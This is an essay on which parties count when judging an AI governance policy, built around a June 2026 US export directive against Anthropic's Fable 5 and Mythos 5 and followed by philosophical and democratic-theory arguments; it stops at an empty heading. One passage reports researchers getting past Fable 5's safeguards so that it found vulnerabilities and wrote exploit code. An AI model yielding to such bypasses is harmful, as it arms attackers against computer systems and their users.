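# Identifying the affected parties when judging an AI governance policy

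## Who are the parties to an AI governance policy?

An AI governance policy is a law, order, treaty or binding company rule that decides who may build, sell, use or obtain AI systems or the chips they run on. Examples include a statute that requires developers to get a licence before releasing a powerful model, a treaty that caps chip sales, and a developer's own rule that only vetted security firms may use its strongest product. Advice and voluntary pledges do not count because nobody has to follow them.

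Whether an AI governance policy is fair, harmful or worthwhile depends on whose gains and losses matter. A rule can help residents of the country that made it and hurt foreigners, or help the public and hurt one company. Two people who agree about every effect of a rule can still disagree about whether it was good because they count different parties. Moral philosophers, democratic theorists, economists and international lawyers have proposed conflicting ways to decide which parties count. Naming the parties makes these proposals easier to compare.

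### Five roles

Suppose a legislature forbids pharmacists to sell a certain cough medicine to anyone under 18. The *addressee* of a policy is the party with a legal duty under it, here the pharmacist, who is fined for making a prohibited sale. The *recipient* is the party policymakers intend to benefit or burden, here the teenagers, even though they have no duty under the rule.

A *constrained party* is anyone who has fewer options because of the policy, whether or not the policy names them. The teenagers are constrained, and so is a young-looking woman of 25 who left her ID at home. A *beneficiary* is anyone whose interests the policy advances, intentionally or not. Beneficiaries include the teenager who would have taken too much and the maker of a rival syrup. A *risk-bearer* is anyone whose chance of a loss the policy raises or lowers, even if the loss never happens. If the medicine makes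 young drivers drowsy, every other road user is a risk-bearer, because the rule makes them slightly safer.

One party can hold several roles. A teenager with a habit of overdosing is a recipient, a constrained party, a beneficiary and a risk-bearer. The wider term *affected party* covers anyone whose interests the policy advances or sets back, including people who only bear or escape a risk. A policy can constrain people with little or no effect on their interests. A healthy teenager who doesn't want the medicine has lost an option and perhaps nothing else.

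Some roles are much easier to fill in than others. Anyone with the text of the rule can identify the addressee. Identifying the recipient takes evidence of what the policymakers wanted, which they may conceal or disagree about. To identify the constrained parties, an evaluator has to compare what people could do with the rule and without it. Identifying beneficiaries and risk-bearers requires a forecast of the rule's effects, which is usually what people disagree about.

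### Counting and having a say

Discussions of AI policy often confuse whose gains and losses count in judging a policy with who should have a say in making it. People have *standing*, in the sense used here, if their gains and losses are counted when someone evaluates the policy. A newborn baby has standing in any sensible evaluation of a vaccination programme but has no vote on it. A judge who rules on a company merger has a great deal of say and ought to have no personal stake in the result.

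The arguments for counting someone also differ from the arguments for giving them a say. It may be enough for the first to show that the policy can make the person's life better or worse. The second must also appeal to something further, such as political equality or consent, and address practical problems such as how billions of people could take part. The all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it, is a claim about having a say, so a person can reject it and still think that every affected foreigner's losses should count when judging the policy.

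### Export controls and compute

An export control is a rule requiring government permission before goods, software or technology may go to foreign countries or foreign persons. The U.S. Commerce Department administers such controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications, under a 2018 statute now in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter. That chapter also counts releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export.

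Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems. Rozenshtein (2026) observes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that, until 2026, rules on chips made up nearly all of export control law on AI. Compute is scarce and concentrated. The United States and China account for about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) in *Sovereign by necessity?*. Most people elsewhere therefore use those systems over the internet, on somebody else's chips. A government with AI developers in its country can restrict foreigners' access by blocking chip exports or, as the United States tried in June 2026, by stopping developers from answering foreigners' requests.

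### The directive of June 2026

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, to defend computer systems against attack.

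Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a government directive, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes the letter's central requirement that Anthropic apply for a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

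The statutory term is "foreign person", which does not mean the same as "foreign nationals", the term used in press reports. Under the U.S. Code, a foreign person is an individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups. The term also covers foreign governments, international organisations, and companies not incorporated or organised to do business in the United States. The class therefore included a French company, the French government and a French engineer on a temporary work visa in San Francisco, but not a French engineer with a green card.

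Commerce used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop semiconductor sales to particular buyers in China. The breadth of this letter was unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) confirms that the licence requirement applies worldwide and identifies two legal grounds for it. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against diversion to military intelligence in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

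Lutnick's stated fear matched the second ground. According to a Reuters report on the letter, carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, he feared that military intelligence in those countries might use the models. The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

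Accounts differ on how dangerous the bypass was. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the bypass enabled a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that several weaker models, some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit.

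Americans lost access to both models, though nothing in the directive forbade them to use either. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. It saw no sure way to exclude foreign persons except to exclude everyone, so it switched off both models worldwide within hours.

The government eased its restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), and Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time. The restrictions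 on Fable 5 stayed in place.

Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the licence requirement, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Global access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Fortune, 2026).

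After the directive ended, users got back a slightly more restricted product. To satisfy the government, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

### Mapping the parties

| Party | Position under the directive | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Needed a licence and faced penalties | Addressee, constrained party |
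| Foreign users, including Anthropic's foreign staff | Had no legal duty, but Anthropic could not serve them without a licence | Recipients, constrained parties |
| American users | Outside the restricted class; lost access because Anthropic could not sort its users | Constrained parties |
| People whom officials meant to protect from cyberattack | Had no duty and no part in the transaction | Intended beneficiaries, risk-bearers |

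A party can belong to more than one row. Suppose a hospital in Ohio was using Fable 5 to look for holes in its own software. It belongs in the third row because officials meant to protect it from attackers, and in the fourth because the shutdown took away one of its defences. Security professionals immediately complained about this loss. SC Media, a trade publication, reported that a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, had sent Lutnick an open letter asking the government to lift the directive. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told the same publication that policy binds defenders but not attackers. Whether the hospital was safer overall depends on the disputed fact about the Amazon report. If weaker models could do the same work, the shutdown took very little away from attackers.

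Legion, a start-up that builds software for lawyers, falls into two other rows. The company is American, so it was not a foreign person, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, who were foreign persons. Legion sued the government on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users perfectly, part of Legion's engineering team would still have lost access, so the harm to Legion was only partly accidental.

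It is also debatable who the recipients were. Lutnick said he was worried about military intelligence services in a handful of countries, but his restrictions covered nearly everyone outside the United States. A nurse in Portugal was therefore a recipient under the order's wording, even though its stated purpose would make her a bystander. Some observers suspected that the real target was Anthropic. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company as a "supply-chain risk", and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models of comparable ability. If officials wanted to punish Anthropic, it was a recipient as well as the addressee. Later events fit the security explanation somewhat better. Commerce lifted the order in under three weeks in return for security commitments, and in the meantime OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, limited the release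 of its own new model at the government's request.

Who is affected depends even more on what the law counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreigner's question over the internet exports anything, because the user sees only a reply, not the model. Mayer Brown adds that the Commerce Department took the same view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. On a narrower reading, the controls would cover only the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, which ordinary users never receive. The restricted class would shrink from most of humanity to some of Anthropic's employees, including researchers who, as Rozenshtein points out, might be needed to fix the flaw.

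A beneficiary is anyone whose interests the policy advances, whether or not the policy was meant to help them. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, judged that Chinese competitors gained ground during the shutdown. The officials who wrote the order surely did not want that, but a complete list of the parties still includes those competitors.

The same events show that a party can have a claim to be considered in a decision without having a say in it. The statement of policy in the U.S. Code permits export controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy of the United States", so American businesses that relied on Fable 5 had a claim to be considered. They had no say beforehand, because an "is informed" letter avoids the public notice and comment that normally precede a regulation. In a letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration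 Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked the department whether it had followed the statute's notice process. Amazon did have influence, since its report started the affair. Foreign users had no comparable way to influence the decision, and Semafor found European officials frustrated at their new dependence on decisions in Washington.

### What the directive leaves open

Whether this was a good policy depends on whether we judge it by its effect on hostile intelligence services or on everyone it constrained. It might have succeeded against the intelligence services, though nobody has published evidence either way. But it also interrupted a product that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom officials had no reason to fear.

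An evaluator who has settled who counts as a party still has to find those people. The government did not publish its letter, and Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. Legion can be identified because it went to court, but a user who went back to an older model left no such record. If the shutdown prevented an attack, the people it spared do not know they were spared.

It is not obvious that losing access to Fable 5 harmed anyone. Legion told the court that it could never recover the ground it lost. But Anthropic's other models kept working, Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and any of Legion's competitors that used it lost it at the same time. Legion was worse off than on 10 June, when Fable 5 was available, but it still had everything it had on 8 June, the day before the release.

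## Should a policy be judged by those it is aimed at or by everyone it constrains?

There are three main answers. Under the *recipient standard*, only the gains and losses of the policy's intended recipients matter. Under the *constraint standard*, only the policy's effects on people whose options it reduces matter. Under the *affected-party standard*, every gain and loss matters, including those of people who keep all their options but become safer or less safe.

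These standards concern whether a policy is fair, not whether it works. If officials restrict a model to keep it from foreign spies, everyone wants to know whether the spies got it anyway. The standards are for judging whether the restriction was also acceptable, given how it affected people.

Let *d* be the change a policy makes to one party's interests, positive for a gain and negative for a loss. If evaluators add up these changes, the policy's value is the sum of *d* over some group *S*, and the three standards differ only in who belongs to *S*. The groups overlap, but one doesn't always contain another. A scholarship, for example, has recipients whom it does not constrain. The healthy teenager in the cough-medicine example is constrained, but his *d* is zero, so including him doesn't change the sum. Evaluators don't have to add up the changes, and some philosophers reject doing so.

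### Standing in the recipient's place

The recipient standard gets most of its appeal from the Golden Rule, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* states as "Do unto others as you would have them do unto you." A policymaker who follows this rule imagines being the person she is about to burden and considers whether she would accept the treatment. Lutnick, for example, would have imagined being the French engineer in San Francisco whom his order, as written, cut off from a model that American colleagues could still use.

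This exercise corrects a bias. Officials hear constantly from their own side and seldom from the people they have decided to restrict, so they are most likely to overlook the recipients' losses. Officials also plausibly owe an explanation to the people they single out that they do not owe to everyone else the policy affects. The recipient standard is also practical, because the officials who wrote a licensing rule for powerful models know which developers they had in mind, even though the rule may affect billions of people in ways nobody can forecast.

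The Golden Rule leaves open who the "others" are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the rule had a narrow social scope in the cultures where it began, so people could follow it faithfully among neighbours and ignore strangers. Tapper's *What Is Wrong with the Golden Rule?* finds four faults in it. One of them, that the rule does not explain how to deal with people who fail to reciprocate, matters a great deal between rival states. If a government shares its safety research because it would like its rival to do the same, and the rival takes the research and shares nothing, the rule gives the first government no guidance on what to do next.

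### The judge and the criminal

Immanuel Kant made a more damaging objection in a footnote to his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He argued that a criminal could use the Golden Rule against the judge about to punish him, since the judge would not want to go to prison and so should not send anyone else there. Kant was discussing the negative form of the rule, which forbids doing to others what one would not want done to oneself. He thought it also failed to establish a duty to help others, because many people would gladly agree to go without help if that excused them from helping anyone.

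The objection also applies to AI. If the recipients of Lutnick's order were the foreign intelligence services he feared, then an evaluator who takes their place has to imagine how much they would want the model. Worse, an evaluator who counts only their gains and losses would rate the order lower the more effective it was.

Two twentieth-century philosophers tried to rescue the rule. Richard Hare, in *Freedom and Reason* (1963), began with a dispute between two people. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put debtors in prison. B wants to have A locked up. But if B holds that creditors ought to imprison their debtors, he must also accept that C ought to imprison him, and he probably can't. Because each debt involves only two parties, it is enough for B to imagine himself in A's place.

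A criminal sentence affects more people than the criminal. If the judge lets a burglar go, he may burgle other houses, and others may follow his example. Hare replied to Kant's criminal that the judge must put herself in the place of everyone the sentence affects, including the next householder. The householder's dislike of burglary then counts as well as the burglar's dislike of prison. This answers the criminal, but it gives up the recipient standard, because he is now only one of many affected parties.

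Alan Gewirth's revision of the Golden Rule, in "The Golden Rule Rationalized" (1978), still focuses on the recipient but changes what the recipient may complain of. People's wants vary too much to be a guide, since some judges are soft-hearted and some people enjoy rough treatment. Gewirth replaced what an agent wants with what the agent has a right to. He argued that nobody can act without some freedom and well-being, so every agent must claim a right to both and grant the same right to the people they act on. A burglar has no right to be left free to rob others, so he has no complaint when a just court stops him.

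Under Gewirth's version, the test for a ban on training an AI model is whether it takes away freedom or well-being to which the developer has a right, not whether the developer wants to train the model. The answer depends partly on whether the training would endanger anyone else's freedom or well-being, so third parties matter here too, because their rights limit what the recipient can claim. In both repairs, the recipient's refusal is no longer decisive, and the recipient standard requires only that the recipients not be left out.

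Neither repair proves that outsiders count at all. In *Moral Rationality*, Gewirth (1972) had already criticised philosophers who equate moral reasoning with the test of acceptability to the recipient. The test belongs to a morality that seeks everyone's good equally, and he listed rivals, from Aristotle to Nietzsche and Hitler, who thought moral rules should serve only some people's good. A convinced nationalist who rejects equal concern for foreigners makes no logical error by refusing to imagine himself in their position. Gewirth thought a separate argument could refute such a person, but few philosophers think he found one.

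### People the policymakers did not have in mind

Officials choose both what a policy aims at and how to describe that aim. The stated purpose and the wording can imply different recipients, as they did in Lutnick's order. An evaluator who considers only recipients must decide which description to believe, and a government that wants a good verdict has reason to choose the description that suits it. The description makes no difference under the constraint standard, which counts everyone the policy constrains. An American security firm that lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June lost as much as if Lutnick's letter had named it.

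The best case for the constraint standard is that a government that takes an option away from someone has used its power on that person, and "we weren't thinking of you" is a poor justification. Defenders of the recipient standard can answer that intentions matter. Most people think that a pilot who bombs a munitions factory, knowing that some neighbours will die, does something less bad than a pilot who aims at the neighbours. That seems right, but it bears on how gravely the pilot wronged them. An assessment of the raid should still count their deaths.

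The constraint standard is also fairly easy to apply, since an evaluator does not need to know anyone's motives. Its weakness is that it omits the people with the most at stake in many AI policies. Suppose a restricted model could help attackers shut down a city's water supply. Most residents have never heard of the model and lose nothing from the restriction, but it may prevent them from losing their water. An evaluator who considers only the burden on the constrained parties ignores these residents, even though protecting them is the reason for the restriction.

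### Universalizability

The affected-party standard includes those residents. Philosophers usually support it by appealing to universalizability, the idea that a moral principle must hold for everyone in relevantly similar circumstances.

Kant's categorical imperative, the most famous statement of the idea, requires people to act only on maxims (principles of action) that they can at the same time will as universal laws. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant allowed no appeal to anyone's happiness, desires or consent when deriving duties from it. The test as Kant understood it therefore does not weigh one party's gains against another's.

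Hare (1997), in *Could Kant Have Been a Utilitarian?*, argued that Kant's requirement to will a maxim as a universal law leads to utilitarianism, the view that the right act produces the greatest total benefit. To will a maxim as a universal law, he reasoned, I must will it for every situation of the same kind, including those in which I occupy somebody else's role. I can't sincerely do that unless I am willing to suffer what the people in those roles would suffer and enjoy what they would enjoy. So I can will only maxims that do best, impartially and all things considered, for everybody my action affects. Hare thought Kant was not a utilitarian but could have been one.

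Hare added that a universal principle does not have to be simple, which matters for anyone drafting a treaty. "Never train frontier models" is universal, and so is "States with a poor safety record may not train frontier models." A government can therefore write a rule that happens to favour itself without naming itself. On Hare's account, though, it must also will the same rule for the case in which its own record is poor. If it would demand an exemption in that case, it is not willing a universal rule.

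The last step of Hare's argument is the disputed one. Someone who imagines occupying every role might want to maximise the total, or might want above all to make sure that no role is unbearable. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians fail to take seriously the distinction between persons. One person can sensibly accept pain at the dentist today for comfort next year, but if I bear the pain and you get the comfort, your comfort doesn't compensate me. Hare replied that utilitarians know people are distinct, and that being fair to them means giving equal weight to their equal interests. This answers the charge of favouritism, but I think Rawls could fairly say that it doesn't answer the charge that a large enough number of small comforts could justify doing something terrible to one person.

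Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, apply a weaker version of universalizability to AI policy. They look for policy changes that people with very different values would want if machines far more capable than humans were on the way, and they admit a recommendation only if it still makes sense when everyone follows it. If the arrival of such machines gave actors A and B more reason than usual to harm each other, the general advice would be to "put greater emphasis on attacking each other". They exclude this advice because nobody would want it.

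The universalizability condition rules out advice that defeats itself. "Build faster than your rival" looks sensible to each developer, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that a race could lead all of them to cut safety research and refuse delays for testing. The condition helps much less when a general practice is good for some and bad for others. If every government with advanced chips withheld them from every government without them, the governments with chips might be very happy with the result. Bostrom and colleagues also state a wider aim, a future considerate to "beings of all kinds whose interests may be affected by our choices", which goes well beyond the condition.

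### Justifiability to each person

Thomas Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), proposed a way to consider everyone's objections without adding them together. In his view, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, an evaluator compares the burden it puts on each person with the burdens other people would bear under the alternatives. A person can reasonably reject a principle if it burdens her heavily and some alternative would burden nobody as much. Each objection must be one person's, so a million people with headaches cannot combine them into a single complaint.

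Scanlon illustrated this with an accident at a television station. Jones is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would mean interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon held that the station must rescue him however many people are watching, because no viewer's disappointment is nearly as bad as Jones's pain. On Hare's approach, a large enough audience would justify delaying the rescue.

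Scanlon's test therefore counts the same people as the affected-party standard, but weighs their claims differently from utilitarianism. It also keeps the best feature of the recipient standard, which is that a policymaker has to give the person who loses most a justification that person could accept. Under Scanlon's test, though, that person may be someone the policymaker never thought about.

### A ban on frontier training, with numbers

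A hypothetical treaty shows how much the two standards can differ. Two states, Arden and Belmar, build frontier AI models. A third, Corvia, builds none but plans to buy access to the next generation for its understaffed hospitals. The treaty's drafters aimed it at Arden and Belmar. It forbids anyone to train a more powerful model for ten years.

The treaty lowers the chance that a new model causes a catastrophe during those ten years from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. A catastrophe would reduce well-being by 1,000 points in Arden, 1,000 in Belmar, 500 in Corvia and 7,500 elsewhere. The expected benefit of the lower risk is therefore 10 points for Arden, 10 for Belmar, 5 for Corvia and 75 for people elsewhere. People elsewhere could not have afforded the new models anyway, so they lose no options under the treaty.

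Arden loses 40 points in discoveries and sales but saves 45 that it would have spent keeping up with Belmar. Belmar loses 35 and saves 35. Corvia loses 60 and saves nothing, because it was not racing anyone.

| Party | Role | Effects other than safety | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | Recipient, constrained party | +5 | +10 | +15 |
| Belmar | Recipient, constrained party | 0 | +10 | +10 |
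| Corvia | Constrained party | −60 | +5 | −55 |
| People elsewhere | Risk-bearers | 0 | +75 | +75 |

The treaty passes under the recipient standard, with a total of +25 for Arden and Belmar. It fails under the constraint standard, which also counts Corvia's loss and brings the total to −30. It passes under the affected-party standard, with a total of +45.

The two favourable verdicts rest on different reasons. Arden and Belmar would come out 5 points ahead even if the treaty did nothing for safety, because it ends an expensive race. The affected-party verdict depends almost entirely on how much the treaty reduces the chance of catastrophe. Leaving safety aside, the treaty leaves the affected parties 55 points worse off. Each percentage point off the chance of catastrophe is worth 100 points, so the treaty breaks even if it lowers that chance by 0.55 percentage points.

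The constraint standard gives the oddest result. It leaves out the people who would suffer three-quarters of the damage from a catastrophe, so each percentage point cut from the risk is worth only 25 points to the three states together. Even if the treaty removed the whole 2 per cent risk, the states would gain 50 points and lose 55, so the treaty would still fail.

Scanlon's test considers each person's complaint separately, so evaluators must break these totals down by person. Suppose a catastrophe would kill one person in ten. Lowering its probability by one percentage point then lowers each person's chance of dying by one in 1,000. Suppose also that, without the treaty, a Corvian woman with a failing liver would have had a one in 50 chance of being cured by a treatment that a new model discovered. Her stake is about twenty times as large as that of any healthy person elsewhere. If evaluators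 compare people's prospects in advance, she has the strongest complaint and may be able to reject the treaty.

In 1998, Scanlon himself held that a burden counts in full for whoever ends up bearing it, however unlikely it was. The victims of a catastrophe would then have a complaint as grave as hers, and he allowed the number of people affected to break ties between equally grave complaints, which favours the treaty. Johann Frick, in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), defended comparing people's prospects instead. The disagreement is unresolved, and it matters a good deal for AI because the gravest harms are often improbable for any given person.

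On either approach, the drafters should look for a treaty that gives the Corvian woman less to complain about. They might exempt models trained only for medicine, if those are safe enough. Someone who only adds up points can accept the treaty at +45 without looking for a better one, though a utilitarian would also prefer an exemption that raised the total.

### Partiality toward citizens

Governments do not usually claim to be impartial between their own people and everyone else. On a common view, a government is its citizens' agent. They elect it, pay for it and obey its laws, and in return it puts their interests first, as a lawyer does for a client. On this view, US officials who put American interests first when they restrict an AI model are doing their job.

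An impartial argument supports much the same arrangement. Robert Goodin, in "What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?" (1988), compared states to lifeguards. Everyone on a beach has some duty to save a drowning swimmer, but swimmers are safer if each lifeguard is responsible for a particular stretch of water. Similarly, everyone's interests may be better protected if each state is responsible for its own residents. Governments know more about their own citizens, and citizens can remove them from office.

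Neither argument supports ignoring foreigners. An agent cannot acquire permissions that the client never had. If a client may not poison his neighbour's well, hiring a lawyer to do it does not make it permissible, and if individual Americans have obligations to individual Canadians, electing a government does not cancel them. The comparison with lawyers also omits the court. A lawyer can be one-sided because a court hears the other side and then decides, but when one state restricts another's access to chips, usually no court has power over both.

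Goodin's lifeguards also have duties beyond their own stretch of water. If a swimmer is drowning where there is no lifeguard, the lifeguard on the next stretch cannot just watch. People whose own governments have no influence over foreign AI developers are in roughly that swimmer's position. Citizenship has also never meant better treatment in every respect. Goodin noticed that states may do some things to their citizens that they may not do to foreigners, such as conscripting and taxing them.

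The sensible conclusion is that a government may give its citizens extra weight but must give everyone else some. It is hard to say how much extra, though the choice can determine whether a policy is judged worthwhile. Suppose Arden drops the treaty and instead embargoes chips, which constrains other countries but not its own developers. The people of Arden gain 30 points, safety included. Belmar loses 40, Corvia loses 60 and people elsewhere gain 20, so foreigners lose 80 on balance. If a foreigner's point counts for a fraction *w* of a citizen's, the embargo is worth 30 − 80*w*.

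If foreigners count for nothing, the embargo passes easily. If citizens count double, so that *w* is one half, it fails at −10. It passes only if a foreigner counts for less than three-eighths as much as a citizen. Saying that Arden's government may favour its own people is therefore not enough to defend the embargo, because it fails even under quite strong favouritism.

Zero weight also has trouble meeting the condition in Bostrom and colleagues. If Arden may ignore the harm its embargo does to Belmar, Belmar may equally ignore the harm an embargo of its own does to Arden. Suppose Belmar replies with an embargo that raises its own score by 30 points and lowers Arden's by 40. Both countries are now 10 points worse off than if neither had acted, even though each government served its own citizens at every step. Moderate partiality is easier to universalize, because most people in Arden can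 accept that Belmar's government will care more about Belmar as long as it also gives them some weight.

How governments actually weigh foreigners' gains and losses in cost-benefit analysis is a separate question. Their practice may be better or worse than any of these arguments would justify.

### Does a permissive policy have recipients?

A critic might object that restrictions are being scrutinized here but permissions are not. A law that lets developers train whatever they like also affects the public, because it leaves them exposed to whatever the models do. On this objection, the public are recipients of the permissive law, just as developers are recipients of a ban.

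The people who bear a policy's risks are sometimes also among those it is aimed at and those it constrains. Suppose a legislature wants to encourage AI companies and passes a law that stops injured people from suing them. The law deliberately takes away an option the injured people had, so it is partly aimed at them and also constrains them. Evaluators have to count them whether they judge the law by those it is aimed at, those it constrains, or those who bear its risks.

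In ordinary cases, the objection uses "recipient" too broadly. Legislators who permit training usually want new products or tax revenue, and they tolerate the danger to bystanders as a side effect. If people became recipients whenever legislators tolerated a risk to them, nearly everyone would be a recipient of nearly every policy, and the recipient standard would be the same as the affected-party standard.

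But the objection exposes a real defect in the recipient standard, which can approve both a policy and its repeal. The invented treaty passed at +25 because its recipients were Arden and Belmar. Suppose it comes into force, and some delegates then propose to repeal it for Corvia's sake. The recipients of the repeal are the people of Corvia, who would regain the 55 points they lost, so the repeal passes too. A parliament that followed this standard could keep enacting and repealing the treaty. The affected-party standard prevents this because it counts the same people in both votes, so the treaty scores +45 and its repeal −45. Changing a proposal's aim doesn't affect its score under this standard, though the choice of baseline, the situation with which an evaluator compares the outcome, can still cause problems.

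The constraint standard fails differently. Repealing the treaty takes options from nobody in the table, so an evaluator using this standard would count no losses against the repeal, not even the 75 points of safety that people elsewhere would lose. Whether those who create such a risk owe compensation is a separate question, but it would not arise under this standard. Anyone who thinks exposure to danger should count against a permissive law must either adopt the affected-party standard or explain why living under a threat itself reduces a person's options.

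## Does a party count because it is affected, because it must obey, or because it is coerced?

The all-affected principle gives a say to the same people whose gains and losses the affected-party standard counts. Democratic theorists have also proposed two tests that look stricter. Under the *all-subjected principle*, everyone bound by a decision, and only they, should be able to influence it. Under the *coercion test*, a state owes a say to the people it forces or threatens. Theorists designed all three to settle who should have a say, so whether any of them can also settle whose losses to count is an open question.

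### The boundary problem

Before a group can vote on anything, someone has to decide who belongs to it. The British lawyer Ivor Jennings made this point in 1956, writing that "the people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people." The political scientist Frederick Whelan named this the boundary problem in a 1983 essay.

A vote cannot settle who should be included, because someone must first decide who may vote. Suppose a region wants to secede. If only the region votes, it may well leave, and if the whole country votes, it may have to stay. To choose between those two electorates by a vote, the country would need a third electorate, and somebody would have to choose that one too. Whelan concluded that democratic theory offers no clear guidance here. In practice, most of the boundaries of today's democracies came from wars, royal marriages and the decisions of colonial administrators.

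Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, replied that Whelan and others had neglected the distinction between a normative theory as a procedure for reaching decisions and as a standard for judging them. The three tests are attempts to state that standard. Although a voting procedure cannot pick its own voters, we can use a standard to judge whether the wrong ones were picked. South Africa's electorate under apartheid, for example, was wrong because it left out most of the adults who lived there, and people could know this without first holding a referendum.

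### Everyone affected

Scholars usually trace the all-affected principle to the sixth-century Code of Justinian. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, translate the maxim as "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." It began as a rule of private law that required all the guardians who shared a ward to agree before the guardianship could end. The ward, a child with more at stake than any guardian, had no vote. Medieval rulers borrowed the maxim for politics, and Edward I of England cited it in 1295 when he summoned his bishops to a parliament.

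The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its modern form in *After the Revolution?* (1970). He proposed that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. He thought anyone was unlikely to find a better general principle of inclusion, and that it underlay slogans such as "No taxation without representation."

Dahl almost immediately listed reasons to doubt the principle. In a single city, decisions about schools and decisions about land use affect different people, so each might need its own electorate. People with more at stake seem to deserve more influence, which could mean extra votes for big taxpayers. And a friend from Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because American politics mattered so much to them. Fung and Gray suspect that the feature Dahl found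 absurd may turn out to be the principle's merit, since governments now affect so many people who cannot vote for them.

### Why "affected" includes nearly everyone

Robert Goodin took the Latin American friend more seriously than Dahl had. His "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007) argues that the principle, applied consistently, gives almost everyone a vote. Suppose a parliament is about to decide whether to ban chip exports and wants to give a vote to everyone the decision affects. Goodin's argument then runs as follows.

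1. Whom the vote affects depends on how it turns out. If the ban passes, foreign buyers lose their supply. If it fails, they carry on as before and, on a narrow view, nothing has happened to them.
2. How the vote turns out depends on who votes. The ban would probably fail if foreign buyers took part and pass if they did not.
3. The parliament therefore cannot identify the right voters. If it leaves the buyers out, the ban passes and affects them, so they should have had a vote. If it lets them in, the ban fails and does not affect them, so they should not have had one.
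4. The parliament might escape by including everyone whom either outcome would affect. But somebody also chose the options on the ballot, and a different group would have chosen different ones. Universities in poor countries might have added a proposal to send them free chips, which would have affected them a great deal.
5. The parliament must therefore include everyone whom any option on any possible ballot might affect. That is nearly everyone in the world.

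Limiting the vote to the people it will probably affect is still circular, because the odds of each outcome depend on who votes. Goodin concluded that, in principle, we should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere". He admitted that this was wildly impractical and suggested fallbacks, such as limiting what a state may do to outsiders or making it compensate them.

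*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one and concludes that if the principle includes everyone, it cannot serve its purpose of drawing boundaries. The political theorist Terry Macdonald adds that Goodin's version gives the same answer as simple cosmopolitanism, the view that every human being matters equally, so the word "affected" makes little difference.

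Macdonald's solution is to start from existing institutions. Anyone can study who has gained and lost from the US Commerce Department's restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, which began in 2022, but nobody can predict whom an imaginary assembly with unlimited powers would affect. This approach seems right for existing bodies, although it takes their powers for granted. If an institution has never done anything for a group that badly needed its help, a study of its past effects may miss that group.

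### Narrower versions

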